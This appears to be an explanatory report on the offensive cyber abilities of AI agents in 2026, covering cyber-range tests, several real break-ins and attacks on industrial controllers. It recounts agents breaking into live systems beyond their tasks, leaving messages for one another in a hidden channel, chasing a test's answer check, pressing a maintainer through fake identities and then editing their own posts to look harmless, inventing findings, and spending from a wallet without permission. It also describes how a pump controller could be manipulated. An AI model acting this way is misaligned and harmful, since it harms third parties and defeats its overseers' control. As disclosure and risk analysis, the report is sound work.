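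Time horizons are also weak direct evidence about attacks on whole networks. Someone who needs 12 hours to reverse-engineer a program is working on one hard problem and has all the material from the start. The Last Ones takes longer mainly because it contains many problems on different machines, and the agent has to discover what most of them are. AISI had only two ranges in May, too few to calculate a time horizon, so it started building harder ones.

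### Zero Energy

A planted route guarantees that there is something to find, but AISI had some evidence that models could also find routes nobody had planted. In a July 2026 exercise on AISI's own research platform, one model found a five-step route that would let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data, for under £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

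Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research and has no deliberately planted route to the goal. AISI spent five months building it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the security design. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the review found no complete route to the goal. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

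Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes a network with three separate systems of accounts and computers, for corporate, management and research use. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and software on each computer looks for signs of attack. The agent starts on its own machine with a connection to the network but no login. AISI gives it only the goal of obtaining the hash, or scrambled form, of the main administrator's password for the research systems.

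AISI published the results on December 1, 2026 in a technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, and summarised them in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

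| Model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

*Results on Zero Energy.*

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median speed, an attack that began at six on a Friday evening, when Harbour Transit's IT staff went home, would finish before ten the next morning.

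The models also worked in a way AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed theories about how the protected services behaved, designed experiments to test those theories, combined what they had learned on different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. This matters because an agent that only recognises known weaknesses would struggle in a network where nobody has planted any.

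#### What the models did not have to face

AISI intended the agents to break into outward-facing machines first and work inwards from there. An error in the range's router instead let them reach protected internal services directly from their own machine, although they still had no passwords. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI describing this starting position as "assumed compromise". Zero Energy is therefore strong evidence of what the two Astra models can do inside a network, but much weaker evidence that they can break into one.

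The error also weakens the result as a test of segmentation, since it removed one of the barriers between the agent and its target. This is probably the most important caveat for infrastructure, where control systems depend on segmentation. But AISI missed the error in its own checks, even though the network was small and specialists had spent months on it. Operators with larger and older networks have probably made similar mistakes. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to run separate tests from outside and inside the network.

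Other conditions also helped the models. AISI had disabled the safeguards that their public versions have. There was no security team, human or AI, to respond to alarms. The machines lacked recent security fixes, and AISI had turned off several Windows protections, including one that makes login secrets harder to steal, because they did not work well in the simulation.

Some conditions may have made the task harder than a real attack. Zero Energy had no employees to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that build up in a working company. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's premises, whereas most organisations now use cloud services to manage accounts. That difference could help or hinder an attacker. AISI also kept the range disconnected from the internet, a sensible precaution given that agents in another of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations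 without permission. AISI regards the results as a minimum, since better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them.

All 23 successful runs took place on the same network. They show that the two models can break this network repeatedly and that their advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol is not luck, but one network is too small a sample to estimate what share of other networks the models could break.

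The NCSC published its own assessment, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), alongside the results. In it, deputy chief technology officer Peter Haigh wrote that the test does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he also observed that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

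Harbour Transit, with its 2019 test server and shared passwords, would probably be an easier target than Zero Energy, at least until somebody noticed the attack.

### Decoys, alarms and inconsistent runs

The most useful public evidence on how agents cope with decoys and alarms comes from a study outside AISI that used older models. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on eight simulated company networks with a total of 156 machines. Of these, 43 were on a route the designers intended, and the other 113 were decoys. Some networks had antivirus software, some restarted machines during the attack, and some had a simulated defender that reacted to repeated failed logins or noisy scanning.

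Each agent had two hours and at most 500 steps to capture as many machines as it could, starting from a single entry point. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, completed 31.7% of the tasks on average. Claude Opus 4.7 was next with 15.0%, excluding 12 runs that it refused to continue for safety reasons. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 which weaknesses to look for, its score rose to 46.3%. A map of the network alone did little to help several agents, because they still had to work out which machines were vulnerable and how to reach them.

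The same agent often got different results from the same network. GPT-5.5 failed to break into a messaging server with a standard hacking tool in one run, but succeeded in another by writing its own exploit. It completed an average of 31.7% of the tasks over three runs, and 43.9% in at least one of them. Its results varied even more in a separate set of tests on websites, where it found 31 of 110 flaws across three runs, but only 17 of those more than once. A defender who tests a network by running an agent once could easily miss a route that an attacker would find by running it three times.

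Many failures came from poor judgement about where to look. Agents spent much of their effort on machines with nothing to exploit, where an experienced human would have moved on. On one network, they broke into the company's internal wiki but did not search it properly, so they missed passwords that led to the company's source code. The source code revealed a flaw in another program that they needed to continue. PentestGPT-V2, an agent built for hacking tests, failed on the same network. More retries at each step would not have helped here, because the agents did not know the next step existed.

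Agents were better at coping with software defences than at avoiding detection. When antivirus software deleted a malicious file, they could alter the file and quickly regain access. But they repeatedly connected to honeypots, which are fake services set up to reveal intruders, and they left warnings in the logs. Newer models may not be much stealthier. In Irregular's short exercises, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but their scores for evading detection were almost the same.

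Liu and colleagues' scores are now a poor guide to the best models. GPT-5.5 is several releases behind GPT-6.2 Astra, and two hours is short for an attack, given that Astra's median run on Zero Energy took more than 15. The networks also lacked Windows account systems, which were the main target in Zero Energy, as well as cloud accounts and deceptive messages to staff. The findings about noise are harder to dismiss, because Zero Energy did not test stealth. Diario TI reports that Haigh also expects attacks by the newest models to be detectable, though defenders would still have to react in time.

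## AI attacks on live systems

AI agents have broken into real organisations, sometimes on a person's orders and sometimes while working on a task that did not require it. Most of the weaknesses they used were ordinary, and many victims learned of the break-in only when an AI company told them. There is no public evidence that an agent controlled physical equipment in any of these cases, but one agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use.

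### Attacks that people directed

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that relied on Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

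The operators chose the targets and built software that split each attack into small jobs that looked legitimate individually, such as scanning a network or testing a password. They also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Several copies of Claude then mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

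Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People mostly made decisions, approving the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving approval.

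The percentage is only a rough guide to autonomy. Anthropic inferred it from the pace, number and pattern of requests, and it covers only tactical work, not choosing the victims or building the software. The ten minutes a person spent may also have included the most important decision in the attack.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a major discovery, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. These errors probably matter less for break-ins than for spying, because a wrong password fails as soon as the agent tries it, while a false claim about a stolen document can go unnoticed for much longer.

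Criminals have since used agents in similar ways. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker, probably motivated by money, who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and built an agent framework from a coding chatbot and written instructions. The framework collected thousands of credentials in under six hours. It fixed its own errors and changed its network addresses without an operator.

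India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, found criminals using freely available frameworks against Indian organisations. Its October 15, 2026 advisory said these tools had cut the time between first access and final damage from days to a few hours, according to Mint's *CERT-In issues critical alert after autonomous AI agents access live systems*. Victims that fixed only some of their weaknesses faced another, larger attack within days.

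### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to do this; they were supposed to be solving ExploitGym's 898 exploit-writing tasks on computers without direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full abilities. An unreleased research model caused most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

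The agents were looking for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and the agents rarely gave up on a task even when it seemed impossible. Some got onto the internet through previously unknown flaws in an internal software service, then guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions. They also used that service to leave messages for one another, although they were supposed to work separately. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

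Most of the agents had already used public code to work out the secret strings they were meant to capture. But some had read online that ExploitGym also checks whether an agent used the intended flaw, and they told the others. Many kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the continued attacks did not raise the agents' scores.

Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine, according to OpenAI's technical report. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained production passwords and a limited amount of internal data. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* adds that Hugging Face found no sign of changes to its public models or datasets. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

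Some of the agents questioned what they were doing. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on. A monitoring tool flagged the agents' activity on June 27, but OpenAI's on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to its own test four days later.

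This attack is the strongest public evidence of what AI agents can do to a company's live systems. The agents found zero-days in Hugging Face's systems and combined them with passwords that users had left exposed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt at Zero Energy, reproduced one of the exploits. However, the agents had an unusual amount of computing power and could build on one another's discoveries, so the low cost of a Zero Energy run is a poor guide to what this attack would cost a criminal.

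### Fake identities in an AISI test

A few days after OpenAI's disclosure, agents in one of AISI's tests began acting against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. This rate is unreliable because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single agent.

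That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files directly to people. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, where it could not spread.

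On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the test system and stopped every run within an hour. The investigation found no resulting harm. But AISI judged that several attempts had nearly succeeded, and that alert people, rather than a dependable technical barrier, had stopped them.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* notes that AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, but in other runs it had the instructions it needed and still went beyond the task. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its targets were real.

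### Anthropic's and Google's tests

The Hugging Face incident prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. In six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, Claude had broken into a total of three real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the tests, had left the internet connected.

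In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In each run it eventually identified the system as real but continued.

Mythos 5 caused the second incident by publishing a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet. It then concluded that it must be in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026.

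In the third incident, an internal research model could not reach its assigned target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as real. It was the newest of the three models and the only one to stop for that reason. Anthropic sees this as a possible sign of improvement but warns that three incidents in different circumstances cannot establish a trend.

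Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May during tests run by Irregular. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public code repository in the other two. It stopped after identifying the companies as real. According to Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test*, Meta has also disclosed an incident linked to Irregular. Irregular traced these cases to the same security issues in its testing, so they are not independent evidence that every developer had lost control of its agents.

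### The Medicare portal

In June, an AI agent broke into an Australian government website after OpenAI asked it to research public spending on medicine. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and found a way to make the server follow its instructions without needing an account.

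The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent also saw unpublished aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no sign of a wider compromise, but promised to investigate why government systems had missed the breach.

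OpenAI's warning took almost 12 weeks to reach the responsible agency. OpenAI had recorded the breach by August 12 but did not email the agency until September 10, and it used an address meant for tips from the public. Staff first saw the email a day and a half later.

There is at least one case similar to the Medicare breach. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes an agent that got around a block on an unnamed government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. By then OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, not all of them break-ins. The list may well be incomplete, since OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had reported them (Global News, *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*).

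### Ordinary weaknesses, late discovery

CERT-In's October advisory also covers break-ins that AI models carried out without being asked. Several AI developers told the agency that during testing their models had reached live systems at Indian organisations and read business records, including personal data. None of the organisations had noticed. CERT-In did not name the developers, and Hindustan Times notes that Anthropic and Google have not disclosed where the victims of their models' break-ins are, so some of the cases may be the same as those two companies' incidents.

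| Break-in | When it happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Its own security team detected it |
| Three organisations in Anthropic's tests | From April | Anthropic reviewed old test runs in July |
| Three companies in Google's tests | May | Google learned of it in late July |
| Medicare portal | June 19 | OpenAI found it in a review by August 12 |
| Indian organisations | Not public | AI developers found it in internal reviews |

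*Discovery of unrequested break-ins in 2026.*

An agent that scans 9,000 targets produces plenty of detectable traffic, but somebody has to be watching for it, so the victims' silence does not mean that the agents were stealthy. The AI companies had a record of every command their agents had run, which ordinary victims lack. When a criminal's agent breaks in, nobody is likely to tell the victim, so similar criminal attacks may be missing from the public record.

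CERT-In traced all the recent AI-driven incidents it had seen to familiar weaknesses, including passwords in public code, forgotten test interfaces, control panels open to the internet and unpatched software. Anthropic likewise found that Claude had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Harbour Transit's old test server was a similar weakness. Even at Hugging Face, where the agents needed zero-days, they began with credentials that users had exposed.

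According to CERT-In, agents found these weaknesses faster and more thoroughly than human attackers, and sometimes recovered the same exposed credential again and reused it in a separate operation. A forgotten password is therefore more dangerous than it used to be, even if the agent that finds it has no unusual skill.

### How far the test conditions explain the results

These incidents are weak evidence about how often an ordinary public model would attack someone unasked, because in most of them the developers' filters were off and the agent had been told to break into something. Claude had also been given false information about where it was. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened in its three incidents.

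The conditions weaken the evidence about the models' ability much less. Hugging Face's servers and the Medicare portal were running normally, with their usual defences. Removing the filters made the models more willing to attack without making the victims easier to break into. A determined attacker may also get around the filters, as the 2025 spies did for a while by lying to Claude about who they were.

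The Medicare case is harder to attribute to the test, because the agent's task was ordinary research. But the agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the case does not show how often those models would do the same.

A more important limit is that most of these agents did not need to break into any particular organisation. The research model that scanned 9,000 targets needed only one to be weak, whereas someone who wants to stop Harbour Transit's trams has to get into Harbour Transit. The 2025 campaign is better evidence because its operators chose about 30 targets in advance, and they succeeded against only a handful. However, they used a 2025 model, and people approved the main steps.

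Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected the AI companies of advertising how powerful their models were. That could explain some of the dramatic language, but it doesn't explain the incidents themselves well, because Hugging Face announced its break-in before OpenAI came forward and the Australian agency confirmed the flaw in its portal. The details of Anthropic's three cases depend more on the company's own account.

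The cases show that agents can break into some working production systems without human help. They mostly involved models older than GPT-6 Astra, which took no part in the Hugging Face attack, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

### Equipment and payments

In the cases with published details, the agents reached databases, source code, passwords and web servers. None is known to have operated a pump, a signal or any other equipment. Forlini reports that one OpenAI agent changed a live internal system while looking up public data. This is more serious than reading files, but it is not evidence of physical control. Even with people directing Claude, the attack on the Mexican water utility failed to breach the water controls.

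The clearest case of an agent making a payment occurred on June 26, during an OpenAI test. A model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used the funds to pay for something the task required. It had questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned" because the wallet's details were public. OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

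This shows that an agent may spend someone else's money without being asked to, but it is weak evidence that an agent could rob a bank. Anyone with the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can usually spend from it, while a bank transfer may need a second person's approval and have to pass fraud checks.

A separate CERT-In advisory, from October 9, describes thefts closer to the banking system. According to Hindustan Times, attackers stole the digital keys that lenders use to instruct banks to pay out money. They then sent payments from the lenders' own approved servers to accounts they controlled, bypassing the lenders' normal checks. CERT-In thought the attackers might have used AI-assisted tools, but it did not establish that an agent had carried out the thefts by itself.

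Thorsten Holz, who helped develop ExploitGym, doubts that an individual could use a model like Mythos to hack a bank at the push of a button. He says in the Max Planck Society's *AI agents and cybersecurity* that the attacker would also need initial access, knowledge of the bank's network and a way to avoid detection. He also does not expect such models to cause an immediate disaster at well-protected infrastructure, but he sees a significantly higher risk for poorly maintained utilities, industrial sites and municipal systems. Holz said this in July, before either Astra model had solved Zero Energy.

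## From office networks to industrial controllers

In laboratory tests, AI agents have gone from a company's outer defences to its industrial controllers and moved real equipment, with people approving the risky steps. There is no public case of an agent doing this in a working plant. The best-documented attempt, at a Mexican water utility in January 2026, got no further than a login page.

### What changes at the boundary

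Suppose an agent has taken over Harbour Transit's office network and found an engineer's laptop that also connects to the control centre. So far it has dealt with Windows accounts, databases and web servers, which are much the same in every company. The laptop leads to PLCs and a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, the software that staff use to watch and control equipment from a distance.

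The attack now gets easier in one respect. Many industrial protocols, the formats controllers use to exchange messages, were designed when only trusted machines shared the network, so a controller may carry out any correctly formed command without checking who sent it.

Knowing what a command will do is harder. An administrator's account works in roughly the same way on any Windows network, but a PLC runs a program that an engineer wrote or adapted for one site. Its memory holds numbered values, and the value with a given number may be a pump speed in one plant and a door timer in another. The meanings are recorded in drawings and project files, or remembered by an engineer who has since retired.

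### From a written value to a flooded underpass

An attacker wants to flood the underpass that carries Harbour Transit's trams under a main road. Without a pump, the underpass would flood in heavy rain. A PLC measures the water in a pit below the track, starts the pump when the water is 80 centimetres deep and stops it when the level falls to 30.

Telling the PLC to switch off the pump may achieve nothing. A PLC usually runs its program many times a second, and on the next pass it reads a depth of 85 centimetres and switches the pump back on. The pump barely pauses, even though the controller accepted the value the attacker wrote. To have a lasting effect, the attacker has to change something the program relies on, such as the starting level or the depth reading, and has to work out which of several hundred values that is.

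Some obstacles are outside the PLC. If a float switch connects directly to a backup pump, no command to the PLC can disable that pump. If a technician has left the switch on the cabinet door set to local control, the main pump won't respond to remote commands. The dispatchers may see that the pump has stopped and send someone, unless the attacker has also changed what their screens show. Even if the pumps stop, the underpass won't flood on a dry day.

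The float switch is a simple safety system, equipment that prevents harm even if the main controller fails or does the wrong thing. A purely mechanical device can't be hacked over a network, but many safety systems are computers, and some share a network or even a controller with the equipment they protect. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* notes earlier research in which attackers who could run their own code on a PLC gained detailed control over safety logic.

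An attacker who will settle for any disruption has an easier job. Industrial systems handle unexpected traffic badly, so even a failed attack can stop operations, as Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi* points out. An agent that crashes the PLC by mistake could also leave the pump off during a storm.

Attackers can practise some of this without buying equipment. Researchers at Curtin University in Australia have built software that simulates PLCs, sensors and operators' screens on a single computer, according to Help Net Security's *A safer way to break industrial systems (on purpose)* (2025). They intended it for defenders, who can rarely risk testing a live plant. As examples, they simulated a solar power system, a bottling line and something like an electrical substation, and ran attacks that included false sensor readings. An agent could learn general techniques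 in a simulation like this, but not which value in Harbour Transit's PLC is the pump's starting level.

### Cooling Tower

AISI's Cooling Tower is a cyber range that simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which an agent can reach only through an IT network. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested, in April 2026, did not finish. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking operational technology, because it had got stuck in the IT part. GPT-5.5 also failed in the IT part, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, so these early failures are weak evidence of how well either model can attack industrial systems.

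AISI reported in May that the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished The Last Ones twice as often, but a gap of that size could easily be luck, so it doesn't establish that the industrial range is harder. On both ranges, the agent started with access to the network and nobody was defending it.

AISI published the score without describing the model's route, so it is unclear whether Mythos Preview used the control equipment as the designers intended or found a way around part of the range. Shortcuts are a realistic possibility in tests like this. In July AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, although that does not show that any occurred in these three runs. The route matters because a model that worked out what a controller does could use that skill in a real plant, while a shortcut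 might exist only in the simulation.

AISI's headline announcements since May include no newer Cooling Tower result. The two Astra models succeeded in December on Zero Energy, which simulates an office network. That success is good evidence that they could reach the engineer's laptop, but it does not show what they would do with the PLCs beyond it.

### Tests on real controllers

On October 6, 2026, Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consultancy that sells security services, published the results of the most extensive public test on industrial equipment. The company had built an isolated mock factory in Chantilly, Virginia, with hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real PLCs, a SCADA system, a motor and a robotic arm. Its network was divided into zones, as in a working factory. According to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026),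 Booz Allen used two advanced models from leading developers but would not name them.

The models received the network's boundaries and some general directions, but no source code or engineering documents. They met all eight of the company's objectives, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). In one run, a model went from breaching the outer perimeter to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, an agent found the robotic arm, gained administrator rights, mapped the arm's protected areas and movement limits, and moved it.

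The SCADA test is more informative about site-specific knowledge. A model tried to change what the operators saw but edited the wrong version of their screens. It noticed that nothing had changed, found the version in use and took over the control room's display. It also found that one SCADA gateway was already logged in to 14 devices, including every PLC the model had identified.

This suggests that site-specific engineering protects a plant less than it appears to. Staff could not run a plant from unlabelled numbers, so the SCADA system usually has to store what many of the values mean. An agent that broke into Harbour Transit's SCADA server might find the underpass pump on a diagram, with its name and a stop button. The float switch and the local control setting would still be obstacles, but the agent would no longer have to guess which value to change.

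The model also wrote that it could send commands to the controllers and "make the operator screens lie" at the same time. *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, stresses that the model had only inferred this. The test did not show a real operator believing false readings.

In a different test, a model found that a protective relay was repeatedly trying to connect to a communications partner that was not responding. Protective relays trip a circuit breaker when they sense an electrical fault. The model flagged the relay as critical to safety, as its instructions required, and worked out how to impersonate the missing partner. Doing so might have given the model control of the relay under the right conditions.

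Firewalls and segmentation slowed the models down and blocked some of their actions. One PLC at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local control setting prevented a model from starting the motor remotely. But the models often found another method or route.

Human operators approved every exploit and every action that could have a physical effect. Giving approval adds little skill, so the models probably did most of the technical work. But the operators could also stop mistakes, so the tests are weak evidence about how often an unsupervised agent would crash a controller or set off an alarm. Booz Allen chose the objectives and the factory, and nobody has independently repeated the tests. Moving a robotic arm is also a modest goal, and ruining a chemical process without triggering its protections would require far more knowledge of the plant.

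Forescout had much more trouble when it asked Claude to adapt an exploit to a PLC. The work took a lot of expert help and ended with a ruined device. The two results are compatible because the tasks were different. Forescout wanted the PLC to run foreign code, which meant taking control of its memory. Booz Allen's models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, which is far easier and may be all an attacker needs.

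In summer 2025, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, had Claude Sonnet 4 re-create attacks on a realistic model of a water treatment plant. According to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, the laboratory estimated that this took three hours instead of several weeks. Researchers had prepared some of the attack tools. When one failed to get around a Windows security feature, Claude switched to another known technique. By October 2026, Booz Allen's models were writing their own exploits.

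### The Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations. Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's files and asked Dragos to examine the intrusion at a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 items from that collection, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

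The attacker used models from two companies. Claude planned the intrusion and wrote and improved the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models analysed the collected data and wrote up the results in Spanish. Claude's main program was 17,000 lines long and had 49 modules, which used only publicly known techniques for tasks such as collecting passwords and moving between machines. Claude revised the program when parts of it failed. It also built a separate system for controlling compromised machines, and developed it from a basic version to a professional one within two days.

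In January, after getting into the utility's office network, the attacker asked Claude to survey it. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, the attacker had not specifically asked it to look for industrial systems. Claude still recognised one server as a gateway between the offices and the industrial equipment and recommended it as a priority target.

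The gateway's web page required a single password. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of default passwords and passwords based on information it had about the utility, and ran two rounds of automated guesses. None worked, and the attacker moved on to stealing data from other systems.

Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached any control system or could even see what the industrial equipment was doing. Any claim that Claude took control of Monterrey's water is wrong.

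The consequences of guessing the right password are less certain. Staff could use the platform behind that page to monitor and control equipment, and in Booz Allen's factory a gateway with live connections led to every PLC the model had found. A correct guess might therefore have been serious, but the attacker would still have had to learn what the controls did and get past any local protections.

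Claude's choice of target is the most important part of the case. Dragos saw no sign that the attacker knew much about OT or had set out to attack it, yet Claude identified the gateway within hours of entering the network. An AI model makes it less likely that a criminal who broke into Harbour Transit to steal payroll data would fail to recognise the SCADA server.

### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

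The Monterrey attacker had to get through an office network first. Some PLCs are easier to reach because they are connected directly to the internet. Their owners sometimes don't know about the connection, for example when a contractor has set up remote access for maintenance.

In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (August 19, 2026), five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned that attackers were looking for Siemens S7 industrial controllers. The attackers, whom the agencies did not identify, used internet scanning services to find controllers in the United States with outdated software or poor protection. They then used AI to write exploit scripts from public information and disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. They targeted known vulnerabilities and default or badly configured logins, and the agencies did not mention any zero-days.

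The agencies thought the attackers were preparing for later disruption by testing scripts against particular controller models and studying particular facilities. The attackers had read and written values in controllers' memory, but the advisory reports no resulting disruption or damage.

Reading a controller's values may be more useful at this stage. Someone who watches them for a few weeks can see which ones rise when it rains and which change when a pump starts. An engineer could explain the same things in an afternoon, but watching requires no documents or inside help.

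NSA (2026) lists the targeted sectors as manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial facilities. Transport and banking are not on the list, but the agencies warned that attackers are also targeting other makes of PLC. The threatened models include some that Siemens builds for safety functions, so operators cannot assume attackers will ignore their safety systems.

The advisory describes AI only as a tool for writing scripts, so it is not evidence of autonomous attacks. The year's most damaging attacks on industrial systems disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states, and Help Net Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed them to AI.

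### Attack plans and an industrial contest

In the Frenos study of October 2026, the three best commercial models produced workable attack plans about nine times in ten. According to Yeni Şafak, only 2,520 of the company's 16,980 tests asked for a complete attack plan. Another 13,884 tested individual decisions, and 576 were simulated runs.

The top score also depends on how success is defined. Yeniçağ, citing the American news site Axios, reports that the same three models achieved "full success" in only 17.9% to 31.9% of cases. Presumably a plan could count as workable despite gaps like those Frenos acknowledged. The best American open-weight model produced workable plans 5.2% of the time, far less often than the best foreign one. Frenos did not name any of the models, so outsiders cannot tell how current they were.

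Frenos also made the task easier by supplying information about each target. In the Harbour Transit example, this is like telling the model that the laptop connects the two networks and that the PLC runs the underpass pump, then asking what to do next. The model does not have to discover either fact or deal with steps that go wrong. The format could also understate a capable agent's ability, because a written plan with a missing step fails, while an agent that carries out its plan can notice and correct mistakes, as Booz Allen's model did after editing the wrong screens.

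A 2025 contest tested a different skill, making sense of industrial data. More than 1,000 teams entered Dragos's annual capture-the-flag competition on OT, a 48-hour event held that October. In *Cybersecurity AI in OT*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) describe how CAI, an AI agent framework made by their company, Alias Robotics, performed. CAI briefly led after seven hours. It had solved 32 of the 34 challenges when the company stopped it halfway through the event, as planned, and it finished sixth. The top three teams, all human, solved 33 each.

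People fetched the challenges for CAI, submitted its answers and gave it minor hints. CAI also used every official hint and lost points for doing so. The challenges mostly involved evidence such as event logs, recorded network traffic and malicious software, and CAI did not have to attack a running plant. But an agent that can interpret recorded industrial traffic will find it easier to work out what a controller's values mean.

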